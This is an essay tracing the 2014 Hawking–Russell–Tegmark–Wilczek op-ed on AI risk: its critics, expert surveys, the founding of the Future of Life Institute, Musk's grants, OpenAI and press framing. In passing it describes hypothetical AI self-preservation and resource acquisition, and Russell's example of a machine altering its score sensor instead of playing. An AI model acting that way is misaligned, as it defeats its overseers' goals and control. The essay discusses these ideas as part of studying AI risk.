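*The Ethics of the Singularity*, a January 2015 essay on the website of the American broadcaster GBH, argues that engineers had not yet built anything as intelligent as an amoeba. It also presents a dilemma for anyone who builds a superintelligence and follows Bostrom's advice to give it human values. If the machine can't have values, the engineers are only making a safe appliance, but if it can, the essay argues, it is a person and imposing values on it amounts to slavery.

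Russell wanted, roughly, to make a safe appliance, which is hard to do if the appliance can plan better than its owners. The remark about slavery raises a fair question about how people should treat machines with interests of their own, but having those interests would not make the machines less dangerous. The writer seems to have noticed this, because the essay ends with the question of whether the weak can persuade the strong that they matter.

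Russell answered this kind of objection in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a comment he contributed to a discussion on Edge in November 2014. He agreed that some arguments for AI risk were bad, particularly those that extrapolate from faster chips or expect consciousness and evil intent to appear spontaneously. His own concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A machine can make such decisions in pursuit of a goal that leaves out things people care about, a problem he compared to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for. Like Bostrom, Russell expected a capable machine to protect its own existence and acquire resources to achieve its goal.

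None of this requires a machine to understand or feel anything. Russell's argument also answers an objection from Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, whom Ingham and Mollard (2014) quoted in *Artificial intelligence*, a round-up of reactions for the news agency AFP. Tucker thought machines lacked the drive to survive, which people get from evolution and engineers would find very hard to build. If Russell is right, engineers don't have to build it, because a machine with almost any task has a reason to keep running.

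Russell thought government regulation of basic research would be infeasible and misdirected. He wanted AI researchers to aim for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence. He pointed out that fusion researchers treat containment as part of their subject. Muehlhauser of MIRI repeated Russell's two points about goals and survival in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, but did not think they proved that the threat was serious. He thought researchers might find the technical problem easier than it looked, or countries might cooperate as they had to protect the ozone layer.

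The objection would hold if machines needed understanding to be competent. Tony Cohn of Leeds University told AFP that robots did badly in noisy, cluttered places because they lacked common sense, and he did not expect full AI in his lifetime. If he was right about common sense, machines without it would stay weak. But he was predicting what machines can do, so progress could refute him, and by 2026 his prediction looked much less likely to prove right than it had in 2014. Chopra's claim could not be tested this way, because he wrote that no computer would ever have a thought "no matter how much good or bad they wind up doing".

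### Did the alarm distract from nearer dangers?

News reports about Hawking and Musk also annoyed Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had worked on face recognition. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) accepts AI as a set of techniques but objects to the story people tell about it, which he says resembles a religion, with an end of days and an all-powerful being. He thought the story did practical harm. For example, automatic translation depends on examples from millions of human translators, but companies present it as the work of a clever machine and do not pay the translators. This complaint is still relevant, since today's language models learn from an enormous amount of other people's writing.

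Lanier based his argument about danger on a thought experiment in which someone invents a cheap 3-D-printed drone that can kill a person. In one scenario, terrorists or disaffected teenagers print large numbers of them. In the other, an AI does. Lanier thought it made no difference who printed the drones, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He thought society should work out how to stop killer drones from spreading, and he called the worry about the software behind them "a massive misdirection".

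Lanier was right that a limit on killer drones would help in both scenarios. But the scenarios are alike only because he gives the AI and the teenagers the same weapon and the same skill. The op-ed described a machine that manipulates leaders and outsmarts financial markets, perhaps with only an internet connection. No government can ban every tool that a very capable planner could misuse. The software matters even with drones, because a thousand autonomous drones may need no operators, whereas remote-controlled ones would need many, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. Two days before Edge published Lanier's piece, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article by John Markoff about bombs that choose their own targets.

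Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, compares the singularity to an urban legend in *The Singularity* (2015), calling it a story with some scientific plausibility and a punch line that makes people shudder. He argues that the real danger is "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence", and that each step towards it makes sense. People give up mental arithmetic for calculators and maps for satellite navigation. Once a machine diagnoses illness more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. People lose the skills they no longer practise, and credit the machines with an understanding they don't have.

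Sounding like an urban legend is poor evidence that a story is false. Dennett's own warning is good, though, and closer to the op-ed's than he allowed. In both, people hand decisions to a machine that may not do what they want. Dennett feared that the machine would be too stupid for the job, while Hawking and his co-authors feared that it would be too clever to control. The two dangers may compound, because a society that has given up control one sensible step at a time will find it harder to take control back from a cleverer machine.

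Bishop wanted attention focused on autonomous weapons. He belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and worried that poorly designed systems could rapidly escalate a dangerous situation when they faced each other. This was the "artificial stupidity" of his title. He called Hawking both wrong and right because he accepted that AI might threaten humanity's existence in this way without ever becoming more intelligent than people.

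The charge of distraction fails as a criticism of the op-ed, which discusses autonomous weapons and economic upheaval before superintelligence. Even Chopra, who smiled through most of the article, thought weapons that pick their own targets were a real danger. The charge applies better to the press coverage, which mostly left out the weapons, and to the famous sentence from Hawking's BBC interview. But Lanier, Bishop and Dennett did not show that worry about superintelligence had taken effort away from anything else. It could have, since time and money are limited, but it could also have drawn people into the subject who then worked on more immediate problems.

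### Were famous people speaking outside their field?

Some of the attacks were personal. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that an American think tank called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". The sociologist Vassilis Galanos objected more carefully that people with great prestige in other fields had come to dominate the discussion of AI.

The theory behind it comes from Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University. In *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015), they distinguish "interactional expertise", the ability to talk sensibly and usefully about a subject, from "contributory expertise", the ability to do the work oneself. A person can have the first without the second, as Collins found in an experiment described in *faking versus making*. Physicists wrote half a dozen questions about gravitational waves, and Collins, a sociologist who had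 studied that field, answered them alongside a physicist. Other physicists then had to identify the physicist, and all but one chose Collins.

Collins and Evans had mostly asked whether ordinary citizens can have expertise. Galanos added the "expanding expert", who uses prestige from one field to become a spokesperson in another. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) compares such people's statements about AI in the press from 2014 to 2018 with policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos judges the expanding experts' knowledge of AI "questionable", finds that AI experts were mostly absent from the debate, and claims that the warnings affected the policy documents. Galanos recommends that governments bring AI experts into policymaking.

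Hawking and Musk are the main examples. In a later lecture, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says they have "little to no AI programming knowledge". That is fair, but the claim that their warnings influenced governments is harder to accept. A chronology can show that a parliament discussed AI after Hawking's warning, but not that it did so because of him. Companies were spending heavily on AI in the same years, which gave politicians other reasons to take an interest. Better evidence of influence would be drafts that changed after a warning, or documents that adopted Hawking's view where AI researchers disagreed with him.

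Galanos's later doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also makes the influence look limited. It reports that governments came to see AI as a narrow technical field with little or no connection to the old vision of replicating intelligence. Hawking and Musk may have drawn governments' attention to AI, but they did not persuade governments to share their fears.

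The op-ed is a poor example of expanding expertise, because Russell signed it and he had contributory expertise in AI. The other three signatories were physicists writing within their field when they said that no law of physics prevents matter from out-computing a brain. Nobody is an expert on what happens after superintelligence arrives. Muehlhauser wrote for the World Economic Forum that AI scientists know how to build AI systems, but that this doesn't make them good at long-term forecasting. Hawking may also have picked up some interactional expertise from Russell, since they both sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board. The charge of expanding expertise fits the BBC interview much better, because Hawking gave it alone.

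The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had given a similar warning in 1967. In a passage Dowe quoted in The Conversation, Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, but he called the dangers "very serious and the problems very difficult" and wanted many intelligent people to think about them before they arose.

In the later thesis, for which Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, the complaint was more cautious. Galanos still thought that prestigious outsiders did harm by judging AI, but admitted that "there is no way to tell who should have the right" to judge it, because the field began with such a wide scope.

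### What did AI researchers think?

Many AI researchers did not consider the danger negligible, which suggests that famous outsiders did not invent it. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

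Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013, so the op-ed cannot have influenced the answers. They asked people to assume that machines will one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Each respondent then divided a total probability of 100 per cent among five long-term outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance of such machines | Average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
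|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on human-level AI and its risks | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The average across all respondents was 18 per cent, but this reflects the sample more than the field. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, and the attendees were far more worried than the other respondents. Galanos (2019), in *AI hype and experts*, called the data behind Bostrom's book "suspicious" on grounds of expertise, which is a reasonable criticism of the overall average. Muehlhauser avoided the problem by reporting only the answers from the most-cited authors.

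Their 8 per cent is imprecise, because in a group of 29, two people who were certain of catastrophe would raise the average by about seven points. The 71 authors who did not reply may also have been less worried. But even if all 71 would have answered zero, the average for all 100 would be 29 × 8 / 100, or about a 2.3 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. Bostrom had not picked this group for its interest in the subject.

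The most-cited authors gave the two good outcomes a combined 60 per cent chance. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level machines, and they gave it an even chance within thirty years. They therefore agreed with the op-ed that AI could bring great benefits and a real risk of disaster, but they mostly did not expect a sudden takeoff.

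The AI researcher Oren Etzioni later polled his colleagues and thought the results refuted Bostrom's survey findings. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, pointed out that Bostrom's book was influential because it explained the risk, not because of its survey data.

In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents from the top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this as evidence of a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. That overstates the result, because 62 per cent of respondents put the chance below 10 per cent. Still, even if all of those had answered zero, the average would be at least 3.8 per cent.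 The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether the field became more worried. The more recent one is also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

In 2023 it became much harder to attribute the warnings to outsiders. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped to make modern AI possible, left Google that May, and *Taking control* (2023) says he did so to warn about the risk of extinction. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent. Hinton and hundreds of others signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This warning did reach government, since *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, echoed the statement in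 a speech to the European Parliament.

Not all experts shared these fears. LeCun called them "preposterously ridiculous", according to The Living Library, so three men who had shared a prize disagreed. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the experts as "deeply divided". Expertise also does not guarantee good judgement. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) observes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days, partly from opportunism. In a lecture, Galanos treats Hinton's warnings as part of a struggle between rival schools of AI over what "AI" should mean. That struggle may help explain why the press listened to Hinton, but it does not affect whether he is right.

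### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Huw Price, the philosopher who helped found the Cambridge centre, proposed a way to act without settling which experts are right. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering narratives" and asked for discussion of present harms instead. Price saw no need to choose between the two, because decisions about today's AI affect which choices people will have later.

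His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the January 1986 launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that the weather was too cold. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100.

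For AI, Price suggests a standard closer to that of airline safety. Airlines operate about 100,000 commercial flights a day and have three serious accidents a year, or one in about twelve million flights, which he rounds to ten million. He treats this as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. The burden of proof therefore falls mainly on people who want to dismiss the danger. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French AI expert, complained to AFP in 2014 that Hawking had no evidence that technology would develop separately from humans. Price's rule would require Ganascia to be extremely sure that this would not happen.

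Price thought it mattered who gave a warning. He advised people to listen to experts, as far as they can identify them, and stressed that Russell was not a fringe figure. But under his rule, a warning deserves attention even if only a minority of experts support it, and attacks on the experts' motives matter only if they bear on the quality of the advice.

Almost any imaginable disaster can meet a threshold this low, or Russell's "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". Nobody can be sure to one part in ten million that a new technology won't cause a catastrophe. Airlines know their accident rate from a vast number of flights, but superintelligence has no record. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that the unknowns grow so fast in longer forecasts that planning around them is impractical. Mistaken caution can also do harm, because if AI could end disease, as Hawking and his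 co-authors hoped, stopping it for no good reason would lead to many deaths.

The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on what people are asked to do. A weak case can justify some research, because research is cheap, but stopping AI altogether would require a much stronger one. Hawking and his co-authors asked only for attention and research, so Price's rule supports their request, provided that something distinguishes AI from all the other disasters people can imagine. The opinions of AI researchers help to distinguish it. Russell's account of badly specified goals helps more, because it describes how the harm could happen, and readers can judge it whether or not they trust Hawking on AI.

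## What did the op-ed lead to?

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark writes that the op-ed "triggered a wave of media coverage" about AI safety. By his account, the wave continued until the end of 2014, and Elon Musk, Bill Gates and other technology leaders joined in. A great deal happened over the next twenty months, but most of it had other causes. The op-ed's clearest effect was to bring together two of its authors, Tegmark and Russell.

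In the table, "came first" means that the op-ed appeared earlier but there is no good evidence that it made a difference.

| Date | Event | The op-ed's part |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2014 | First meeting of the Future of Life Institute | None, since the op-ed began there |
| 24 May 2014 | Public launch of the institute at MIT | Publicity at most |
| June, August and October 2014 | Elon Musk's warnings | Came first |
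| July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Came first |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter | Helped |
| January to July 2015 | Musk's $10 million and the first grants | Helped indirectly |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman's essay on machine intelligence | Came first |
| December 2015 | Founding of OpenAI | Came first |

### The Future of Life Institute

Tegmark's New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about things unless he had thought seriously about how he could help. During his book tour for *Our Mathematical Universe*, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a non-profit organisation. On 22 January they persuaded the physicist Anthony Aguirre to join them over dinner in Santa Cruz. The next week Tegmark visited DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had just bought for about $650 million, and came away feeling that it might "solve intelligence",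 as its founders hoped. The following evening, Jaan Tallinn agreed over Skype to give the new organisation up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, became the fifth founder a few days later.

The institute therefore had its founders and its first money more than two months before the op-ed appeared. About thirty people came to its first meeting, at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March. (*The Week* put the meeting in April, but Tegmark's date is more plausible, because the op-ed had to go through many edits and several rejections before 19 April.) Those at the meeting agreed that the first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. In an interview published for the institute (Davey 2017, *Transcript*), Tegmark said that they expected AI to change the world sooner and more dramatically than climate change would.

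Wilczek suggested that they start with an op-ed, to make the issue harder to ignore. Tegmark then recruited Hawking, whom he knew, and Russell, whom he had never met. In his account of how the op-ed came about, Tegmark does not mention *Transcendence*, which opened a month after Wilczek suggested the article. The film was probably a convenient occasion for an op-ed that the institute wanted to publish anyway.

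The *New York Times* and many other American newspapers rejected the op-ed, so Tegmark posted it through his Huffington Post blog account. Arianna Huffington, the site's co-founder, wrote that she was "thrilled to have it" and put it at the top of the front page. This placement makes it more surprising that so little coverage of the first version survives. Tegmark doesn't mention *The Independent*, whose version the technology sites picked up. If the op-ed did start a wave of coverage, the *Independent* version probably contributed more than the Huffington Post one.

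FLI's public launch followed on 24 May in a lecture hall at MIT. Wilczek was not one of the five founders, but the Future of Humanity Institute listed him as a board member when it advertised the event. He spoke on the panel about near-term AI and autonomous weapons, Tallinn took the longer-term questions, including the singularity, and other speakers covered genetics and the economy. In *FLI launch event @ MIT*, Tegmark (2014) promised a discussion of how people could improve "the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks", the same phrase that ends the op-ed. The op-ed may have brought a few more people to the launch, but FLI would have opened without it.

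### Bostrom's book and Musk's warnings

The op-ed put Hawking's fame and Russell's expertise behind a concern that few people had taken seriously, and it mentioned four small institutes to a mass readership. This probably made some difference, but it is hard to tell how much, because a better explanation of the danger came out within three months and the people who spoke up next cited that instead.

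Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Bostrom had been working on the subject since the 1990s, and a scholarly book due out in July must have been almost finished by April, so it owed nothing to the op-ed. According to Brundage, earlier writing on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and books by journalists. *Superintelligence* gave readers a single, careful argument they could recommend to one another. It also explained why a superintelligence might do harm without hating anyone, which the op-ed had not done.

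Elon Musk had been interested in AI before either publication, and had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. On 17 June 2014 he told CNBC that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on them, because he thought the technology could be dangerous. In August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and compared AI with nuclear weapons. His best-known warning came on 24 October, at an MIT symposium on aerospace. Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype* describes an audience of engineers and students who had mostly come to hear about rockets. When someone asked about AI near the end, Musk said that with it "we are summoning the demon". He also said it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", a remark that Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* later repeated.

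Musk must have heard of the op-ed, since he had a small part in the film it discussed. It might have encouraged him to speak in June. But he had invested in AI companies before it appeared, and when he recommended something to read, he chose Bostrom. The evidence that the op-ed influenced Gates is even weaker. He said little about the subject until January 2015, when he told Reddit users that he agreed with Musk.

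Press coverage is better evidence for Tegmark's claim. In the institute's newsletter of 27 November 2014, Galef (2014) listed recent articles in the *Financial Times*, *Computerworld* and the *New York Times*. The *New York Times*, which had rejected the op-ed that spring, ran a piece featuring Hawking, Bostrom and Musk. Hawking had not yet given his BBC interview, so he was most likely included because of the op-ed, and perhaps also because of his conversation with John Oliver in June.

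James Barrat also quoted the op-ed in an April 2015 article for the Huffington Post, part of which *Huffington Post article supporting our work!* (Omohundro, 2015) reproduces. He chose its sarcastic question about whether the experts were surely doing everything possible to bring about the best outcome. By then he could have used the much more famous sentence from the BBC interview, but the question suited his complaint that companies were developing products instead of studying safety. He credited it to Hawking alone, leaving out the other three authors. The op-ed thus gave journalists a famous scientist to cite.

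### The Puerto Rico conference

The op-ed contributed most to the next event, a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark expected leading AI researchers to be wary of an invitation from outsiders to discuss a controversial subject. He therefore used Tallinn's money to make the conference free, held it at a beach resort in winter and gave it the least alarming title he could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". After a year of headlines about killer robots, he also banned the press.

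Tegmark considered Russell's help the most important part of preparing the conference. They had first met in person in a Paris café in June 2014, two months after publishing the op-ed together. Russell's standing in the field allowed Tegmark to add AI leaders from universities and companies to the organising committee, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Many attendees would probably not have come if the invitation had been only from Tegmark, a physicist at MIT.

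Russell might well have organised something similar without Tegmark. He had proposed a researchers' retreat to GiveWell before Wilczek suggested the op-ed. He also named four other people for GiveWell to consult, and three of them, Bostrom, Bart Selman and Murray Shanahan, appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico. So does Jacob Steinhardt, one of the two people who interviewed Russell. Tegmark and Russell both advised the Cambridge centre as well, so they would probably have met eventually. The op-ed led them to meet earlier, which mattered because the conference took place only nine months after the op-ed appeared.

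The participants summarized their agreement in an open letter. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reports that Russell drafted it and signed it first. Musk was the 37th to sign, and more than 8,000 people eventually did, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The signatories asked for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and declared that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had complained in the op-ed that there was too little research. The letter came with a detailed list of research topics that computer scientists who agreed with it could start working on right away.

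Russell gave Quanta an example of what this work might involve. DeepMind had recently trained a program to play Atari games using only the picture on the screen and the goal of raising the score. It would be relatively easy to prove that this program could never change its goal, because it can act only inside the game. If it had a robot arm, it might alter the part of the console that reports the score and get a perfect result without playing. Proving that a machine will never do this is much harder, particularly if it can also rewrite its own program.

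He also wanted machines to learn people's values by watching them, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a score and searches for behaviour that raises it. In the inverse version, the program observes a person's behaviour and tries to infer the score the person is trying to raise. For example, a household robot might see its owner get up, grind brown beans in a noisy machine, do something complicated with hot water and then look happy. It should conclude that people value coffee in the morning.

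None of this came from the op-ed. Russell traced his concern back to a section of his 1994 textbook headed "What if we do succeed?", and *AI and Uncertainty* places a turning point in his thinking on the Paris Metro, one winter evening in 2014, as he listened to choral music on his way to a rehearsal. The slides for a talk by Russell, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, include the op-ed's aliens, who now send an email and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office, but he had used the aliens before the op-ed too. He ends the talk by calling for "a fundamental change in the way the field defines itself", which the op-ed did not call for. Tegmark described the purpose of the open letter in nearly the same way, as redefining the goal of AI.

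### Musk's money

On 4 January 2015, at the conference, Musk pledged to fund a research programme on AI safety, to which he gave $10 million. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied to the Future of Life Institute for grants. In July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with some of the money coming from the Open Philanthropy Project. The largest award, $1.5 million, went towards a research centre led by Bostrom, and the others averaged about $150,000.

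Russell had expected the field to wait a long time for government money, but a private donor funded it sooner. The sums were very small compared with what companies spent on making AI more capable, but they paid for researchers in ordinary university departments to work on the subject, as Tegmark's group had wanted from the start.

All four of the institutes named in the op-ed had a part in the programme. The Future of Life Institute ran it, Bostrom's centre was a joint project of Oxford and Cambridge, and a team at MIRI won a grant. Hardly anyone else worked on the subject in 2015, so a donor who cared about it had few other places to send his money, and the overlap is weak evidence that the op-ed had any influence. The field was small enough for Russell both to advise the programme's organiser and to receive one of its grants. In *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*,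 a notice for a debate on 30 June 2015, the Future of Life Institute introduces him as a board member and grant recipient.

Musk would probably have worried about AI without the op-ed, but he might have spent his money differently. He made his pledge at a conference organised by Tegmark and Russell, whose collaboration began with the op-ed. The op-ed therefore contributed to the pledge, although this did not depend on anyone reading it.

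### Sam Altman and OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published an essay called *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine would not need to be evil to be dangerous, just as people wash their hands without any ill will towards bacteria.

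Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic, but he did not mention the op-ed or any of its authors. Like them, he was impatient with people who put the subject off, and he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger and then ignore it because it seemed far away. But he could easily have reached that view through Bostrom. He had first planned to write only about what to do, and added the essay on why to be afraid after people who read his drafts made it clear that he needed one. Ten months after the op-ed, even readers close to Altman apparently still needed the basic argument.

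Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges and Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Neuron Makers traces OpenAI's origin to Bostrom's book, Musk's warnings and a tension between safety and capability. Concern about Google also played a large part. Altman had written to Musk in May that somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did so first. In July, Tegmark watched Musk argue late into the night with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, at a party in the Napa Valley. Page thought that digital life was the natural next step in evolution and accused Musk of being "specieist" for preferring carbon-based life. Musk has since often given this disagreement as a reason for starting OpenAI.

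The only plausible link between the op-ed and OpenAI is the Puerto Rico conference, which Musk and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, both attended. The link is weak, because they had other ways to meet and Altman is not among the people named in the group photograph. If the op-ed gets credit for OpenAI, it should also get some of the blame for the AI arms race it described, since OpenAI became one of the fastest competitors.

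### What the authors did next

Hawking signed the January 2015 letter, and in July he, Russell and Tegmark signed another calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The public appeals became stronger after Hawking died in 2018. In March 2023 Tegmark and Russell signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May Russell signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Wilczek has been much less prominent in these campaigns.

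In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and, as quoted by The Decoder, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute. Russell signed, but he saw the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures and said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as quoted by The Daily Beast. Tegmark was blunter, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" and that experts want to ban it. The institute's poll had found that 5 per cent of American adults supported the unregulated development of advanced AI, which does not mean that the other 95 per cent opposed a race.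 The more relevant figure was the 64 per cent who agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable.

The institute has also continued to campaign on autonomous weapons, a subject the op-ed raised. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a binding treaty on these weapons at their November conference.

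## Did public talk move from the singularity to AI risk in 2014?

Neither the 2025 statement on superintelligence nor the one-sentence warning of May 2023 mentions the singularity. Twenty years earlier, people who had heard that machines might overtake them had probably heard it from Kurzweil, who called the event the singularity and looked forward to it. Public talk seems to have changed in between. The spring of 2014 looks like a good candidate for when it changed, because four well-known scientists then used a film about the singularity to call for research on risks.

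If public talk moved from the singularity to AI risk in 2014, the press should afterwards have used "singularity" less and "risk" or "existential threat" more. It should also have quoted different people and treated the subject as a problem to work on.

The op-ed fits the claim fairly well. In the version printed in The Independent, Hawking and his co-authors use "singularity" once, in quotation marks, as Vinge's name for an explosive transition. They use "risks" three times and never mention Kurzweil. Right after mentioning the singularity, they ask whether people can control superintelligent machines and point out how little research there is on the problem.

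But the op-ed does not use the later vocabulary either. It does not contain "existential threat", and "existential risk" appears only in the name of the Cambridge centre. It also lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had dropped "Singularity" from its name in January 2013. If the op-ed had been published two years earlier, the institute's name would have made the word appear a second time.

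### What newspapers printed

The best test would count "singularity" and "existential risk" in the same newspapers each year, and compare the number of articles that mention each term with the total number about AI. The total matters because it grew so much. For example, if 10 of a newspaper's 100 articles about AI mentioned the singularity in one year, and 20 of 400 did a few years later, the number of such articles would have doubled, but their share of the coverage would have fallen from 10 to 5 per cent. None of the studies below makes this comparison, though each provides part of the answer.

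The longest record comes from Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears it expressed from a list that included the fear of losing control of powerful AI systems.

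The share of AI articles that expressed this fear was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s, but the counts are small. The workers found the fear only 231 times in thirty years, fewer than eight times a year on average, so a handful of articles could make any one year look like a turning point. Some of these cases may also be errors, because a paragraph counted if just one of the three workers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted should not have been.

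The clearest date Fast and Horvitz give is late 2009, when articles about AI began to multiply. By 2016 their share of the newspaper had more than quadrupled, according to Fast's summary for HackerNoon. Fast and Horvitz could not explain the rise, but noted that it followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind most of today's AI, and a front-page story about the Asilomar panel, which Horvitz had co-chaired. A 2009 article on the subject, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The *New York Times* was therefore treating the danger as a matter for researchers five years before it rejected the op-ed.

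Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years, and both kinds grew quickly in number after 2009. Fast and Horvitz also checked whether the rise in fear of losing control appeared on Reddit. They trained a program on the *New York Times* paragraphs, ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence, and found a similar pattern.

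Fast and Horvitz's study can't show whether the word "singularity" was fading, because the workers marked ideas rather than words. The list had two entries for the singularity, one for the hope that it would bring benefits such as immortality and one for the fear that it would replace or kill people. An article about Hawking's warning could fall under the second entry, under loss of control, or under both. They describe no trend for either singularity entry.

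A search for exact words avoids this problem but has others. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis for articles containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a marked rise only from about 2017. She looked more closely at the roughly 200 from British newspapers.

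The oldest British article Nerlich found, from October 2007, previewed a television series whose guests included Kurzweil and Bostrom. Kurzweil's name then disappeared from the British articles, while Bostrom's kept appearing. In 2012, Nerlich writes, the new Cambridge centre put "existential risk" on the media map, although some tabloids called it a centre for Terminator studies. The op-ed is her main entry for 2014, and Musk's name appeared more often from 2015.

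Kurzweil's disappearance from these articles shows only that British journalists stopped naming him when they wrote about existential risk from AI. Every article in the set contains "existential risk", so the set excludes any article about Kurzweil and the singularity that didn't use the phrase. The search therefore can't show that Bostrom replaced him in public discussion of AI.

The search phrase also misses much of what happened in 2014. The op-ed matches only because it names the Cambridge centre. An article that reported only Musk's remark about our "biggest existential threat" and Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race would not match. Some of the delay until 2017 may therefore reflect when journalists adopted the phrase rather than when they started to write about the danger. The rise after 2017 is also hard to interpret, because newspapers were printing more about AI of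 every kind.

The best-documented shift towards talk of AI risk came much later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news coverage from before and after the release. It sorts words into "frames", the kinds of situation they bring to mind, such as a warning or a risky situation. Frames to do with danger became more common after the release, especially the "warning" frame. Journalists also wrote more often about "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what the risks were or who faced them.

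This supports the view that the big change came with ChatGPT, but less strongly than it might seem. The study tested for a break in 2022 and found one. Nobody has published the same comparison for the months before and after the spring of 2014, which might also show a break, though a smaller one. The frames also cover dangers such as crime and deception, so a newspaper's coverage could become more "risk-focused" without mentioning superintelligence.

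### What the public believed

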